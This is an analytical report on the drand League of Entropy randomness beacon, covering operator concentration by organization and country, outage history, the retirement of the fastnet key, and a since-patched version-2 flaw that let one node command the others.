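In May 2025 Randamu launched the Threshold Association, a Swiss non-profit based in Zug, to govern and standardize threshold cryptography (Randamu, 2025). By August 2026 the association described itself as the League's steward, responsible for operating and maintaining it. Swiss law requires an association to have written statutes, so this one should have rules on membership and voting. The association does not publish them on its website, or explain there whether League members get a vote in the association.

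### From nodes to organizations

Since one operator may run several nodes, fewer than t organizations may be able to forge a signature. The smallest group that can do so consists of the operators with the most nodes, added in descending order until together they run at least t nodes. The smallest group that can stop the network is formed the same way, but needs only n − t + 1 nodes.

The calculation needs a list of nodes and their operators. Every drand network has a group configuration that, according to drand, contains all the nodes and the threshold. The League's membership pages do not include the mainnet's current configuration, so the numbers have to come from older, less complete evidence.

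Some operators ran several nodes. When the mainnet had 18 nodes in early December 2020, QRL and Tierion had not yet joined, which left 13 of the organizations named that August. The League planned four more nodes for those two alone. The drand team ran three nodes in September 2024. Kudelski Security mentioned three sources of randomness in the League's 2020 announcement, but a source need not be a separate node.

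If each of the 18 organizations on Cloudflare's list ran at least one node in the 12-of-22 network of October 2023, there were four extra nodes. Any eight organizations that included the owners of those extra nodes would have 8 + 4 = 12 nodes, enough to forge a signature. Any seven that included them would have 7 + 4 = 11, enough to stop the beacon. The result is the same whether one organization ran all four extra nodes or four organizations ran one each.

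| | Nodes needed | Organizations needed |
|---|---|---|
| To forge | 12 | 8 |
| To stop | 11 | 7 |

Each extra node in this example lowers both organization counts by one. Common control has the same effect, so a useful count groups nodes by who can log in to them. Cloudflare's list has separate entries for EPFL and C4DT, which is part of EPFL. If one person at the university could give orders to both teams, seven organizations could forge signatures and six could stop the network. Counting Protocol Labs and Randamu as two independent members would also have been misleading, because Randamu's staff looked after Protocol Labs' nodes.

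The 2019 network was even more concentrated. It had eight beacons, and three were enough to stop it. Jovanovic and Barman were EPFL researchers, according to EPFL EcoCloud's *EPFL in global consortium for distributed randomness* (2019), and Gailly had started drand there. If the three of them and EPFL each ran a beacon, people with ties to one university had four.

### From organizations to countries

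A government can put pressure on several organizations at once, so for a treaty the number of countries matters more than the number of organizations. The League of Entropy's November 2025 directory lists countries for each of its 24 entries.

| Country | Entries for this country alone | Entries shared with other countries |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 6 | 2 |
| Switzerland | 6 | 0 |
| China | 3 | 0 |
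| Germany | 1 | 1 |
| Singapore | 1 | 1 |
| Chile, France, Portugal, South Africa, United Kingdom | 1 each | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 1 |

The directory mixes node and relay hosts and may be out of date. It has no Spanish entry, although UPC had joined four months earlier. It therefore can't show how the mainnet key's shares are distributed. If each of the 24 partners ran one node in a single network, the lowest threshold drand allows would be 13. At that threshold, 12 absent nodes would stop the network.

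The United States and Switzerland have twelve entries between them, not counting the two shared ones. Operators in those two countries could stop the network on their own. To forge a signature, they would need one more node, from either of the partly American partners or from any third country. Under these assumptions, forgery requires thirteen organizations but only two or three governments.

It would be much easier for a government to stop the network than to forge its signatures, since it would only need to order the machines switched off. To forge a signature, it would have to extract the shares from the machines, preferably without the operators warning their colleagues abroad.

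An organization and its server can also be in different countries. League of Entropy's *EPFL C4DT* lists both countries and the hosting provider. C4DT is under Swiss jurisdiction, and its node is in Lausanne with Switch, the Swiss universities' network provider. By contrast, an American company that rents a server in Frankfurt would be exposed to two governments, because the US could give orders to its staff and Germany could seize the machine. Such a node belongs in both countries' totals. Operators in different countries may also rent from the same cloud company, whose employees could then reach several nodes.

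The default network and quicknet have different keys but run on the same nodes, including C4DT's. A group of operators large enough to forge signatures on one could therefore probably forge them on the other.

### How independent are the members?

The League describes its members as unrelated organizations that handle information security independently of each other. They run their own machines, and most have no common owner, but many are in similar lines of business. Of the 18 organizations on Cloudflare's list, ten work mainly on blockchains or related storage networks: Automata, ChainSafe, cLabs, the Ethereum Foundation, IPFSForce, KEN Labs, Protocol Labs, QRL, StorSwift and Tierion. If Protocol Labs had three nodes in the 22-node illustration and the other nine had one each, the ten would have 12 nodes, exactly the threshold.

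The shared industry of these ten companies matters because some members, or their customers, use the beacon themselves. Filecoin's storage providers use it to choose who produces each block, as Karma HQ explains. A provider who had secretly gathered t shares could compute future random values and know in advance when it would be chosen. Tierion switched its Chainpoint service from the NIST beacon to drand when it joined. Arbitrand, a randomness company, relies on drand for its own applications, according to its page on the League of Entropy's site, and DIA, which supplies data to blockchain applications, joined to use the beacon. Nothing suggests that the ten have ever conspired, and companies in the same industry are often rivals.

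Relying on the beacon also gives these members a strong reason to keep their nodes running. Filecoin says its block production relies on the beacon, and it gave Randamu a grant for relays and quarterly resharings. A member whose business stops when the beacon stops is unlikely to join a blocking group, but it may have more to gain than a university does from learning the beacon's values early. Its interest in the beacon is therefore good evidence that it will be reliable, but not that it would refuse to collude.

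Business and personal ties also connect the members. Romailler and colleagues told the League that some members might want to become partners in Randamu's commercial products. In June 2025 Hong Yu, StorSwift's vice president and its representative in the League, endorsed the partner programme in a press release by Randamu (2025). All of Randamu's founders came from Protocol Labs, according to the League of Entropy's page on the company. Jovanovic was ZKV's spokesman when it joined in 2025 (Journal of Cyber Policy, *ZKV Joins the League of Entropy to Strengthen the Global Network*).

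Few people know how to run such systems, so some movement between members is inevitable. An engineer who kept a copy of a share from one job and later administers a node elsewhere could have access to two shares. If no resharing had taken place in between, both would count toward the signing threshold. Adding universities from outside the blockchain industry would weaken these ties between members. Three of the four organizations known to have joined in 2025 are universities, though it is unclear how many of them hold a share of the mainnet key.

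## Outages, and how networks lose their margin

The interruptions on the League's public record had ordinary causes, such as bugs, missed upgrades and a badly configured web server, rather than collusion among operators with ties to each other. They affected different parts of the system. When fewer than t nodes can reach one another, the group stops signing and produces no new value. When a relay fails, the new value exists, but users get an old one or none at all. A user's own software can also wrongly reject a genuine value.

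A halt in signing is hardest on users because they cannot get the value anywhere else. According to Filecoin's *Drand*, Filecoin storage providers could not create blocks while the beacon was down. Once the League's nodes had caught up, the providers would backdate blocks to fill the gap. They could leave these blocks empty or try to build the ones they might have made at the time. Building them could earn a provider rewards, but that provider might fall behind a majority that had skipped part of the gap.

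### The mainnet's record

The maintainers describe the mainnet as running without interruption. In August 2021 drand wrote that the mainnet had run "without disruptions" since July 2020, and in February 2024 McClurg referred to its "100% uptime". At the end of February 2026, drand's status page showed 100.0% uptime for the previous 90 days. None of these statements covers the 21 months from March 2024 to November 2025.

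The record also starts just after a planned break. According to drand's log of the July 2020 relaunch, Protocol Labs had shut down its old node by 14:34 UTC on 21 July and opened its first new access point at 15:40 the next day. Anyone who relied on Protocol Labs for values went without them for about 25 hours.

All these figures come from people who helped run the network. The status page tracks three Protocol Labs nodes, with separate entries for each node's public access point and for whether it delivers fresh values. It therefore shows whether one operator's relays were working but not how many of the other operators' nodes were signing, so a network one failure away from a halt would still score 100%.

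An access point can answer requests even when the node behind it isn't part of the network. In July 2020, Protocol Labs opened a third access point, although its third mainnet node would not join until the next resharing. In the meantime, the new access point forwarded requests to another access point.

Outsiders cannot work out the uptime from old random values, either. After a halt, the nodes produce the rounds they missed, and the signatures don't show when they were made, so an hour-long halt would not show in the archive. The million rounds that drand celebrated in 2021 therefore don't show that each value came out on time. Only someone who had recorded the arrival times could check that.

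Filecoin provides some indirect evidence. It has depended on the beacon since October 2020, so a long halt would have stopped its block production, and its storage providers would have noticed. It is therefore credible that the mainnet had no long outage in its first years. But a delay of a round or two could easily have gone unreported, so the figure of 100% rests on the maintainers' word.

### Old values and failed checks

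On 4 December 2024, some users who asked the public relays for the latest value received an older one. drand's *Inconsistent `/latest` caching responses* (2024) traces the fault to a web server in front of the relays, which stored answers and reused them because the relays sent no expiry time with them. The team reported the problem at 10:56 UTC and declared it resolved at 18:22. Users who asked for a round by its number got the right value throughout.

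An outdated value passes the signature check because the group did sign it, so users also need to compare its round number with the current time. On quicknet, which has 3-second rounds, a one-minute-old value is 20 rounds behind. A lottery that skipped this comparison could draw its winners with a number that was already public.

A more disruptive failure hit Filecoin on 16 September 2024, when many of its nodes stopped following the blockchain with the error "failed to verify beacon". According to Filecoin's *Node out of sync / partial network outage* (2024), the team began investigating at 17:25 UTC, had identified the cause by 18:39 and closed the incident at 19:43, when patches were out and the affected nodes were recovering. These reports span 2 hours and 18 minutes, though individual nodes may have been stuck for longer.

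The fault was in Lotus, a program that many Filecoin nodes run, so the League had nothing to repair. Lotus 1.29.0, released two weeks before the failure, used a new version of the library that handles BLS signatures, and that version didn't work properly. A patch restored an older version, according to the Lotus commit *chore* (rjan90, 2024). The commit describes the newer version as "causing invalid BLS signatures", while Filecoin's incident report describes a failure to validate signatures, which fits the error message better.

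The League has also had the reverse problem, in which users' software accepted signatures it should have rejected. On fastnet, a predecessor of quicknet, a programming error made the nodes compute their signatures in a non-standard way. According to Randamu's *fastnet to be sunset long live quicknet*, every checking program the team tried accepted them. The error was discovered only when an outsider tried to verify the signatures with a program written in C++.

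Filecoin's operators could recover by installing new software, but a chip that wrongly rejected genuine signatures would also reject the signed update meant to fix it. Parties to a firmware treaty would therefore want to check each signature with several independently written programs before sending an update to any chips, and to test the chips' own checking code especially thoroughly.

### From twelve nodes to eight

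The best-documented halt in signing happened on the League's testnet on 21 February 2024, but its causes went back to May 2023, when the nodes run by DIA and IPFSForce dropped out of a resharing. With all twelve of its nodes and a threshold of seven, the network would have had a margin of five, meaning it could lose five nodes and still sign. Without those two nodes, the margin was three.

On 10 January 2024 the League upgraded another test network, quicknet-t, to a trial release of version 2. Nodes on the new release could not connect to nodes older than version 1.5.7. This also affected the default test network, because operators run several networks from the same drand installation. cLabs had not taken part in the upgrade. According to McClurg, it had neither updated its node since then nor given a substantive reply, and the node lost contact with the remaining nine.

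While preparing for the same upgrade, someone new at KEN Labs ran the wrong command and overwrote the node's own key pair for the default network. This mistake, together with problems in the node's proxy server, stopped the node from working and left eight nodes, one more than the threshold.

None of these losses stopped the beacon. Seven nodes out of eight produce the same signature as seven out of twelve, so users could not see the margin shrink. The operators could have noticed, but each loss was harmless on its own and none forced anyone to act.

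### The upgrade of 21 February 2024

The League had planned a resharing for that day, which could have restored the margin. The operators had to install version 2.0.2 beforehand. Protocol Labs went first and saw no problems, but IPFSForce's node then failed to start. It had skipped an intermediate upgrade after dropping out of the May ceremony, and its key file lacked a field that the new version required. The drand team quickly published version 2.0.3 to deal with this.

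As more operators upgraded, their nodes began to lose their connections to one another. Earlier versions of drand could handle TLS, the standard encryption for internet connections, themselves. Version 2.0.2 left this to a proxy server that each operator was supposed to run in front of the node. To make testing easier, the developers had also let nodes fall back to unencrypted connections, and the operators' nodes were now doing so. Some nodes sent unencrypted data to machines that expected encryption, and others sent encrypted data to machines that expected none.

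The team was slow to recognize the cause because it had seen the same error message before, when operators had misconfigured their proxies. It first suspected the proxy at Automata, which had reported the error. The message disappeared when the team restarted its own nodes, so the team assumed old connections had caused it. Then other operators reported similar errors, and restarting no longer helped. Logs from QRL finally showed that its node had stopped encrypting its connections to all the other nodes. Version 2.0.4 fixed the fault, and the network recovered as operators installed it.

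The machines had been running throughout, but too few could communicate to reach the threshold of seven. They occasionally completed a value, but not fast enough to catch up. The default network and two others, testnet-g and testnet-unchained-3s, lost about 45 minutes in total, while quicknet-t remained fairly stable. Romailler's *Retro on the drand testnet outage of Feb 21, 2024* describes the three networks as down for that time, although they did complete some values. The unencrypted connections did not endanger the beacon's integrity, because nodes sign their messages and verify those they receive.

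Once the network had caught up, the team went ahead with the resharing and ran into further bugs:

1. The coordinator's node could not draw up a proposal, because it tried to fetch new signatures even from nodes that were leaving. The team installed a corrected version on that node alone.
2. When the coordinator sent out its proposal, another node rejected the signature on a message it was passing along. The team could not tell which nodes had received a valid proposal. It was already past midnight for operators in Asia, so the team aborted and prepared to start again.
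3. The software compared the new proposal with the aborted one instead of the last completed ceremony, and refused it. Every operator now had to stop the node, clear the failed attempt by hand and restart.

Some operators had no more time that night, and the team called off the ceremony. McClurg later thought the abort might have been unnecessary. The team could have continued if it had asked the operators to check their nodes and found that they all had the proposal.

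### The maintainers' diagnosis

McClurg blamed "a storm of multiple bugs" for the outage and wrote that the team should have made many small releases instead of one large one. The team had now failed twice in a row to bring version 2 to the testnet, and he apologized to the members for wasting their time. The team promised more tests and said it would ask operators to upgrade more gradually before future ceremonies.

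He saw "ceremony fatigue" among the members and did not think the League could keep holding ceremonies at awkward hours. Better code would only partly relieve the fatigue. If tired operators put off the next resharing, nobody replaces the lost nodes and the margin keeps shrinking.

Every additional network makes this worse, since each needs its own resharing. States that kept separate keys for each chip manufacturer would face the same extra work.

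Version 2 introduced asynchronous ceremonies, so operators no longer have to take part at awkward hours. But this would not have prevented the problems with the cLabs and KEN Labs nodes. One operator missed an upgrade and did not respond properly to messages, and the other had a new person running the node. Any organization that maintains a rarely noticed machine for years will have such lapses.

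### What each lost node costs

A simple calculation shows how quickly the risk grows as nodes drop out. Suppose each remaining node works 95% of the time and fails independently of the others. With n nodes, the probability that fewer than t are working at a given moment is

P = Σ C(n, k) · 0.95ᵏ · 0.05ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to t − 1

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k nodes out of n. With eight nodes and a threshold of seven, all eight are working 66.3% of the time and exactly seven are working 27.9% of the time. For the remaining 5.7% of the time the network cannot sign.

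| Nodes left (threshold 7) | Failures needed to stop signing | Chance of a stoppage at any moment | Expected downtime per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 1 in 90,000 | 6 minutes |
| 10 | 4 | 1 in 970 | 9 hours |
| 9 | 3 | 1 in 120 | 3 days |
| 8 | 2 | 1 in 17 | 3 weeks |

Losing a third of its nodes made the network about 5,000 times as likely to be down at any moment. This assumes that each node works 95% of the time, which is pessimistic for a well-run server. If each node worked 99% of the time, the chance of an outage would be about 1 in 370 with eight nodes and roughly one in a billion with twelve, so losing four nodes would increase the risk by an even larger factor.

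The League could have regained some of its lost margin in May 2023. It had chosen a threshold of seven for twelve nodes, but only ten had working shares. If those ten had reshared the key among themselves, they could have lowered the threshold to six, the minimum that drand allows for ten nodes. After the two losses in January, stopping the network would then have taken three further failures instead of two, and the chance of a stoppage would have been about 1 in 170 instead of 1 in 17. The drawback is that six colluding nodes, rather than seven, could have forged a signature. When the mainnet had similar trouble in September 2020, the operators ran more ceremonies the same afternoon.

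If each of the eight nodes had worked only 95% of the time, the test network would have been down for about two and a half days between the January upgrade and 21 February. McClurg mentions no stoppage in those six weeks. The individual nodes were probably more reliable than the example assumes, and the network stopped because a fault hit many of them at once.

### When nodes fail together

The calculation multiplies the nodes' failure rates, which is valid only if the nodes fail independently. That assumption fails if all the nodes run the same program. Suppose a twelve-node network also has a shared fault that disables every node for one thousandth of the time. Its expected downtime rises from six minutes a year to about nine hours. Adding nodes doesn't help, because the shared fault disables them too.

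Upgrades are a likely time for such faults. Operators tend to install a new version within a short period, often just before a ceremony, because nodes with different versions may be unable to complete it together. It is safer to upgrade a few nodes first and wait, but the margin limits how many can be upgraded at once. A network that can lose five nodes and keep working can try out a release on up to five of them. In February 2024 the test network could have risked only one node at a time. The wait must also be long enough for the fault to appear, and the encryption bug caused no visible trouble when only Protocol Labs had upgraded.

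Some bugs stay hidden for much longer. McClurg noted that the security flaw a StorSwift engineer reported in February 2025 had been in the shared software for eight months.

The nodes of the Ethereum blockchain run several programs written by different teams. When one of these, Prysm, developed a fault, the share of validators (the participants who vote on new blocks) taking part fell from about 97% to 77%. According to an incident report on Ethereum's notes site, the drop roughly matched Prysm's share of the network. The other programs kept working. Prysm's developers shared a remedy at 4:35 in the morning, but it took hours to reach everyone, and participation did not fully recover until 9:15.

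Restarts can cause new failures. The Sui blockchain halted three times on 28 and 29 May 2026, for a total of almost 16 hours. According to Bitcoinist's *Sui Reveals What Caused Three Mainnet Halts After Major Network Upgrade*, the first two halts came from crash bugs connected with an upgrade. The third came after validators restarted, when a scheduled changeover exposed an older bug in how the software saved the state of its randomness system.

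Spare capacity also fails if everything passes through one component. The randomness beacon on the Algorand blockchain sends its values through three independent providers, using three parallel threads of one process. *Brief Randomness Beacon availability incident*, a post on Algorand's forum, explains that a configuration change meant to improve monitoring crashed the process before it started any of the threads.

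Treaty parties could reduce this risk by requiring at least two independently written programs and barring the parties from all upgrading on the same day. But two programs need two sets of experts, and they can implement details of the protocol differently. Staggered upgrades leave known security flaws open for longer on the nodes that go last, so an urgent security patch would force the parties to choose between risking a shared failure and risking a break-in.

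### Watching the margin

Operators can measure their margin by monitoring the individual nodes. Romailler's *Observing Randomness* describes the system the drand team built for this. Each node publishes measurements in a standard format and can fetch those of the other nodes over the connections they already use for signing. Any member can therefore monitor the whole network without operators having to open their firewalls further.

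Before a ceremony, the measurements show which version each node is running, whether it has restarted recently, whether it can reach all the others, and how far it has got in the ceremony. In normal operation, they also show the latest round each node has produced, when it did so, and how much the nodes' clocks differ. Protocol Labs' nodes collected the data once a minute and displayed it on a dashboard.

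The dashboard includes a grid of which nodes can connect to which others. In a network of eight nodes with a threshold of seven, each node needs partial signatures from six of the other seven. A node that loses two of its seven connections can't complete a value by itself, even if all eight machines are working. A count of running machines would have missed the February 2024 fault. The team later used the grid to find misconfigured firewalls and connection bugs before they could spoil a ceremony.

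Romailler acknowledges two blind spots in the system. A new node doesn't appear until the ceremony that admits it has finished, so the team can't watch it when it is most likely to have problems. Because Protocol Labs' nodes gathered the data, a node that couldn't reach any of them disappeared from the dashboard, even if it was still signing with the other nodes. Another member could fix the second problem by collecting the data from its own node.

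Monitoring also doesn't make anyone act. A list of versions would have shown that cLabs was behind, but the team already knew that and couldn't get the node upgraded. Romailler gives no margin at which the League would have to reshare. A group could set one, for instance by holding a new ceremony when a twelve-node network is down to ten. The network could then lose three more nodes and keep working while the group organized the ceremony.

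A group that signs firmware would need such a rule more than a beacon does, because it could fall below its threshold months before anyone noticed, and by then it could no longer reshare. Regular trial signatures would reveal the decline in time if the group counted the valid partial signatures from each party instead of only checking the finished signature. If the parties also shared measurements like the League's, each would learn which software the others run and when their machines restart. Some governments would hesitate to reveal this because it would help attackers.

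## Retiring a shared key

A group may also have to give up a key that it can still sign with. The League had no production users when it restarted with a new key in July 2020. It had some by 2023, when it had to replace the key of a network called fastnet only months after launching the network. People had been encrypting messages that could be opened only with fastnet's future signatures.

### One wrong digit

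Fastnet went live on 1 March 2023 and produced a value every three seconds. It was the first mainnet network to support timelock encryption, which keeps a message unreadable until a chosen time. drand (2023) announced on 28 March that this feature was ready for general use.

The developers had also made the signatures smaller. drand's curve has two groups of points, G1 and G2. A point takes 48 bytes in G1 and 96 in G2. The default network puts its signatures in G2 and its public key in G1, and fastnet did the reverse. A network publishes its key once but a new signature every round, so short signatures save more space than a short key.

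When a node hashes a message to a point on the curve, it adds a domain separation tag, a fixed text that keeps different uses of the hash function apart. The same message with a different tag gives an unrelated point. RFC 9380, a standard for hashing to elliptic curves that was then about to be published, recommends separate tags for G1 and G2. *kyber-bls12381* (2022), drand's code library for the curve, had a single global variable for the tag, set to the G2 text. Fastnet therefore hashed its messages to G1 with the G2 tag. The correct tag, which appears in noislabs' independent checking program *drand-verify*, differs by one digit.

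The mistake did not expose the key. A verifier tests whether e(H(m), S) = e(σ, g₂), and the test works as long as signer and verifier use the same tag. A program that follows the standard computes a different point for H(m), so it rejects every fastnet signature.

### Why the tests missed it

The League had opened a test version, testnet-g, in February. Romailler's *fastnet is being sunset, long live quicknet* lists drand's own TypeScript client and two Rust programs by outside developers among the programs that wrongly accepted the signatures. No official test vectors (sample inputs with their correct outputs) existed for BLS signatures in the two groups. IETF's *BLS-signature* (2026) shows that the specification for these signatures was still a draft in July 2026.

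Romailler doesn't explain why the outside programs made the same mistake. One likely reason is that their developers tested them on drand's values. Without official test vectors, a developer whose program rejected those values would probably assume the program was wrong and copy drand's tag.

The outsider with the C++ program reported the problem on drand's Slack around June. Within weeks, a second team building its own timelock scheme on fastnet reported it too. Romailler concluded that drand needed test vectors from several implementations, and that early users take two or three months to start testing. But the League had taken at most a month to move the design from testnet to mainnet.

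### Four options and a vote

Correcting the tag on fastnet itself would have made existing programs reject all new values. The League considered four other options:

| Option | Effect on users | Cost to the League |
|---|---|---|
| Keep fastnet and document the error | Current users unaffected; new developers have to handle non-standard signatures | Fewer people adopt the network |
| Launch a corrected network and keep both | Current users unaffected | About 90% more load on the nodes, and more old code to maintain |
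| Launch a corrected network and stop fastnet at once | Current users lose their service and have to switch in a hurry | No period of double work |
| Launch a corrected network and phase fastnet out | Users have months to switch | Double work for those months |

The 90% figure fits the increase in signatures. Every 30 seconds, the nodes made one signature for the default network and ten for fastnet. A second fast network would add ten more to those eleven, an increase of 91%.

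The members voted for the phased shutdown, which the League announced on 3 July 2023. The announcement does not include a vote count. Only members could vote, so the people whose messages were at risk had no say in the decision.

To reduce the double work, the League planned to admit no new nodes to fastnet and to cut it from 21 nodes with a threshold of 11 to 14 nodes with a threshold of 8. Seven failed nodes, instead of eleven, would then stop the network, but the effect on reliability would be small. If each node worked 95% of the time and failed independently, the network would be down for about a minute a year. The loss of secrecy mattered more, because eight colluding nodes, instead of eleven, could now work out the key and open every locked message early. Someone who had locked a message in March, relying on the higher threshold, could not have detected the change from the public key,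 which stayed the same.

The replacement, quicknet, has the same three-second rounds but the correct tag and a new key. The League planned to launch it in July on both the testnet and the mainnet. The testnet version started on 13 July, but the mainnet version did not start until 23 August. It began with 22 nodes run by 18 organizations, according to drand's *Timelock Encryption*.

### Messages that stay locked

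Users who only needed random numbers had to change a stored public key and the way their software checked signatures to move to quicknet. Timelock users faced a harder problem because of how the encryption works.

To lock a message until round r, the sender picks a random number k and computes two values from the group public key S:

U = k·g₂ and K = e(H(r), S)ᵏ

The sender encrypts the message with a key derived from K, attaches U and throws k away. When round r arrives, the nodes publish its signature, σ = s·H(r), as they would for any other round. Anyone with the encrypted message can then recover K:

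e(σ, U) = e(s·H(r), k·g₂) = e(H(r), S)ᵏ = K

drand's full scheme adds a check that the encrypted message is valid, but the principle is the same. Only fastnet's signature on round r will do. Quicknet's signatures come from a different s, so they cannot open a fastnet message. Signatures made with fastnet's key and the corrected tag would not have worked either, because H(r) would have been a different point.

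The League announced that its members would delete their fastnet shares when the network stopped. They would then be unable to sign later rounds, even if they all wanted to. A message locked to one of those rounds would stay sealed until someone built a quantum computer powerful enough to break the curve.

The members had alternatives to deletion. They could have published s, but this would have made every message readable at once, however far off its unlock date. They could also have kept their shares offline and signed individual rounds on request, since an unchained network can sign any round without the signatures from earlier ones. But the operators would then have had to guard the shares of a retired key for as long as the longest lock lasted. Deletion kept the locked messages secret but prevented the people who wanted to read them from doing so.

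How much this matters depends on what people locked. drand suggests using timelock encryption for sealed-bid auctions, quizzes, votes and passing on passwords after a death. Under the July 2023 plan, fastnet would have run for nine or ten months in all. Auction bids need to stay sealed for days or weeks, so few would still have been sealed when it shut down. A password meant for an heir could stay locked for decades. Aragon ZK Research's *TimeLock Cryptographic Service*, which relies on the League's beacon, lets users choose a date up to ten years away.

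Romailler advised developers to tell their users to lock such messages again on quicknet. This works only if the sender is alive, can be reached and has kept the original.

The messages are permanently unreadable only if the operators delete their shares, which nobody can verify. Anyone who gathered 11 of the 21 shares from before the cut, or 8 of the 14 that the League planned to issue afterwards, could still recover the key. A user whose message is locked until after the shutdown therefore cannot rely on being able to read it or on it staying secret.

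Messages locked to rounds before the shutdown are safer, but they still depend on someone keeping the old signatures, because nobody can recreate those signatures once the shares are gone. If fastnet ran until the end of October 2024, it produced about 17.6 million signatures, or roughly 840 megabytes. Anyone could store that much, but the League didn't promise an archive in its announcement.

### A deadline that kept moving

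| Date of notice | What it said about fastnet |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | It will stop in December 2023 |
| October 2023 | Three more nodes will leave in November, and it will "most likely" stop in the first quarter of 2024 |
| 2024 | Users must move to quicknet by 31 October 2024 |

In 2024, drand published a final deadline about ten months after the original shutdown date. In a later copy of the July 2023 announcement, Randamu replaced the December date with "as soon as possible" but left in two warnings that messages locked until December 2023 or later would be lost. The delay probably saved some of those messages, because if fastnet kept signing until the final deadline, people could open anything locked until a date between January and October 2024.

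The public record doesn't explain the delay, but it suggests some possible causes. The League planned to rehearse on testnet-g before shutting down fastnet. According to drand's *testnet ceremony post mortem* (2024), testnet-g was still running on 21 February 2024, so the rehearsal was at least two months late. The maintainers were struggling to release version 2 at the time, and they also moved from Protocol Labs to Randamu before they set the final deadline. Shutting down a working network may have been less urgent.

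It is also unclear when fastnet stopped, but it was most likely between the end of October 2024 and March 2025, when drand's *Developer* listed only default and quicknet on the mainnet and called fastnet "deprecated". Its nodes may still have been signing at that point. In June 2026 drand's guide to its web interface still listed fastnet as operating, but then gave quicknet's details, so the name is probably a leftover. By July 2026, drand's list for developers had default, quicknet and evmnet.

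The page "fastnet sunsetting dates are set" should settle the matter, but the version on drand's new website lacks the dates promised in the introduction. The rest of the text is one unrelated sentence about a widget for the note-taking program Notion, repeated several times. drand's list of posts from January to August 2025 includes no announcement that fastnet had stopped or that the members had deleted their shares.

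### Users the League cannot see

The League could not tell its users about any of this directly. A drand value includes its own proof, so people can copy it and pass it on without the League knowing. Romailler wrote that contacting users to warn them of a shutdown was therefore "not an option". A relay's operator can count requests, but not the people who get values second-hand. Timelock senders are even harder to find, because once they have the public key they can lock messages without contacting anyone.

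That left public notices, which reached developers who were paying attention. noislabs' *Changelog* (2023) shows that its program supported the corrected signatures by 19 July 2023, 16 days after the announcement and a month before quicknet reached the mainnet. In December noislabs renamed fastnet's key type so that developers would have to choose explicitly between the two networks. It deprecated the old name, which still worked and still referred to fastnet. This kept existing programs from breaking but let their owners go on using the retiring key.

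The maintainers were slower to update their own instructions. Until 15 October 2024, the guide to their timelock program named fastnet as the only mainnet network that supported timelock encryption, although the program already used quicknet by default. drand's *Updating to v1.3.0, removing fastnet* (2024) corrected the guide 16 days before the deadline. For more than a year after the League announced the shutdown, anyone who copied the guide's example could have locked a message to fastnet.

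Old copies of software can keep using a retired network even after the guide is corrected. In May 2026, a third party's copy of *tlock* still had fastnet as its default network. Its users would probably get an error message, because the program asks a relay for the network's details. A program with the public key built in would give no such warning and could go on locking messages to rounds that nobody will ever sign.

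Romailler recommends that developers design applications that can switch to a new public key. Chips with a key fixed in their hardware could not do this, and switching keys doesn't help with messages already locked to the old one. Senders who worry about a shutdown could lock one copy of a message to each of two independent beacons, so that either could open it. But the message would be only as secret as the weaker beacon, since enough colluding nodes in either one could open it early.

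## Dependence on one code base and one maintainer

The League's operators run their own machines, but almost all of those machines run the same program. For several months in 2024 and 2025, a mistake in that program would have let a single member obtain the whole signing key. The drand project promises "no central point of failure" in its introduction to the code, but this is true of the signing key only while the program works as intended.

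### Commands from the wrong machines

A drand node accepts three kinds of connection, each on its own port (a numbered entry point for network traffic). The node sends out random values through the public port. It receives messages from the other members' nodes through the private port, where a firewall should block everyone else. It takes commands from its operator through the local port, which should be unreachable from outside the machine.

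Version 1 had separate interfaces for operators' commands and for messages between nodes. For version 2, the developers rewrote the code for key generation and resharing, and put the commands and messages for both into a single service. Nodes could not have exchanged messages during a ceremony if this service had been on the local port. According to McClurg, the developers chose the private port "in order to get the tests to pass". This choice allowed any node to give commands to all the others. The tests evidently checked that nodes could complete a ceremony together, but not that a node would refuse a command from another node's operator.

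The firewall did not protect against this attack, because it is meant to let the other members' nodes in. A rogue operator, or anyone who had broken into one member's node, could have proposed a smaller group and accepted the terms on the other nodes' behalf. By repeating this, the attacker could have shrunk the group until the attacker's own nodes met the threshold.

drand's minimums for group size and threshold would only have slowed the attack down. Starting from the 12-of-22 network, the fastest route would have been:

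| Stage | Nodes in the group | Lowest permitted threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 22 | 12 |
| After the first resharing | 12 | 7 |
| After the second | 7 | 4 |
| After the third | 4 | 3 |
| After the fourth | 3 | 2 |

An operator with two nodes would have had the key after four ceremonies. An operator with one node would also have had to add a second. The last three nodes would have held shares of the same key that was once split among 22 nodes. Forging a signature in that network took eight organizations on the earlier estimate, but this flaw would have let one organization do it alone.

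### The repair, and whether anyone got there first

An engineer at StorSwift, who uses the name version513, reported the problem on 18 February 2025. He was writing a second implementation of drand in the programming language Rust and had been reading the specification and the existing code closely. The next day, Randamu's team released version 2.1.0, which split the service in two, with the operator's commands on the local port and the messages between nodes on the private one.

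The key was not safe until enough operators had installed the new version, and McClurg doesn't say when that was. In a 12-of-22 network, eleven would have been enough, because eleven repaired nodes form a blocking group and could have stopped the attack if their operators rejected the proposal.

The drand team moved its own mainnet nodes to version 2 only in late September 2024, so the flaw probably exposed the mainnet key for about five of the eight months it was in the software. McClurg is confident that nobody exploited the flaw on any major drand network, because an attack would have been "loud and immediately obvious". This is a good argument for the League, because the first resharing alone would have thrown out ten nodes, and their operators would have seen them stop signing.

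Still, he infers this from nobody having raised an alarm. The operators' logs should record every ceremony, but McClurg doesn't mention anyone searching them. His argument would also be much weaker for a group that signs only a few times a year, because the operator of an excluded node might not notice for months.

### Why the reviewers missed it

The rewrite ran from 2022 to the middle of 2023 and produced about 70,000 lines of code to review. McClurg writes that the team reviewed every line, but in large batches that stayed open for a long time, which made it easy to lose track of the overall change. Outside auditors had examined the changes to the cryptography. He may be referring to the audit and fuzzing report from the Filecoin Foundation, dated December 2023, that is listed on drand's press page.

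Even a flawless audit of the cryptography could have missed this mistake. The shares, commitments and signatures were all computed correctly, but the node accepted commands from people who were not authorized to give them. Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of random inputs to make it fail, is also poorly suited to finding such a fault, because the software treated running another operator's command as normal operation.

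Other projects have made similar mistakes. According to the release notes for *ssvlabs/ssv-dkg v3.1.1*, SSV Labs' key generation tool used to check only the first message in a batch of resharing requests against the authorized owner, and now checks all of them. Trail of Bits made eight other findings in the audit where it found unchecked commitments, including that a node did not verify whether the sender of a signature was the participant it claimed to be.

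McClurg promised no more rewrites on this scale, because the team regards drand as feature complete. He also hoped to raise money for further audits and to set up a fund to pay people who report flaws, which the team had not managed to do. The discovery came from a League member that had chosen to write its own version of the software.

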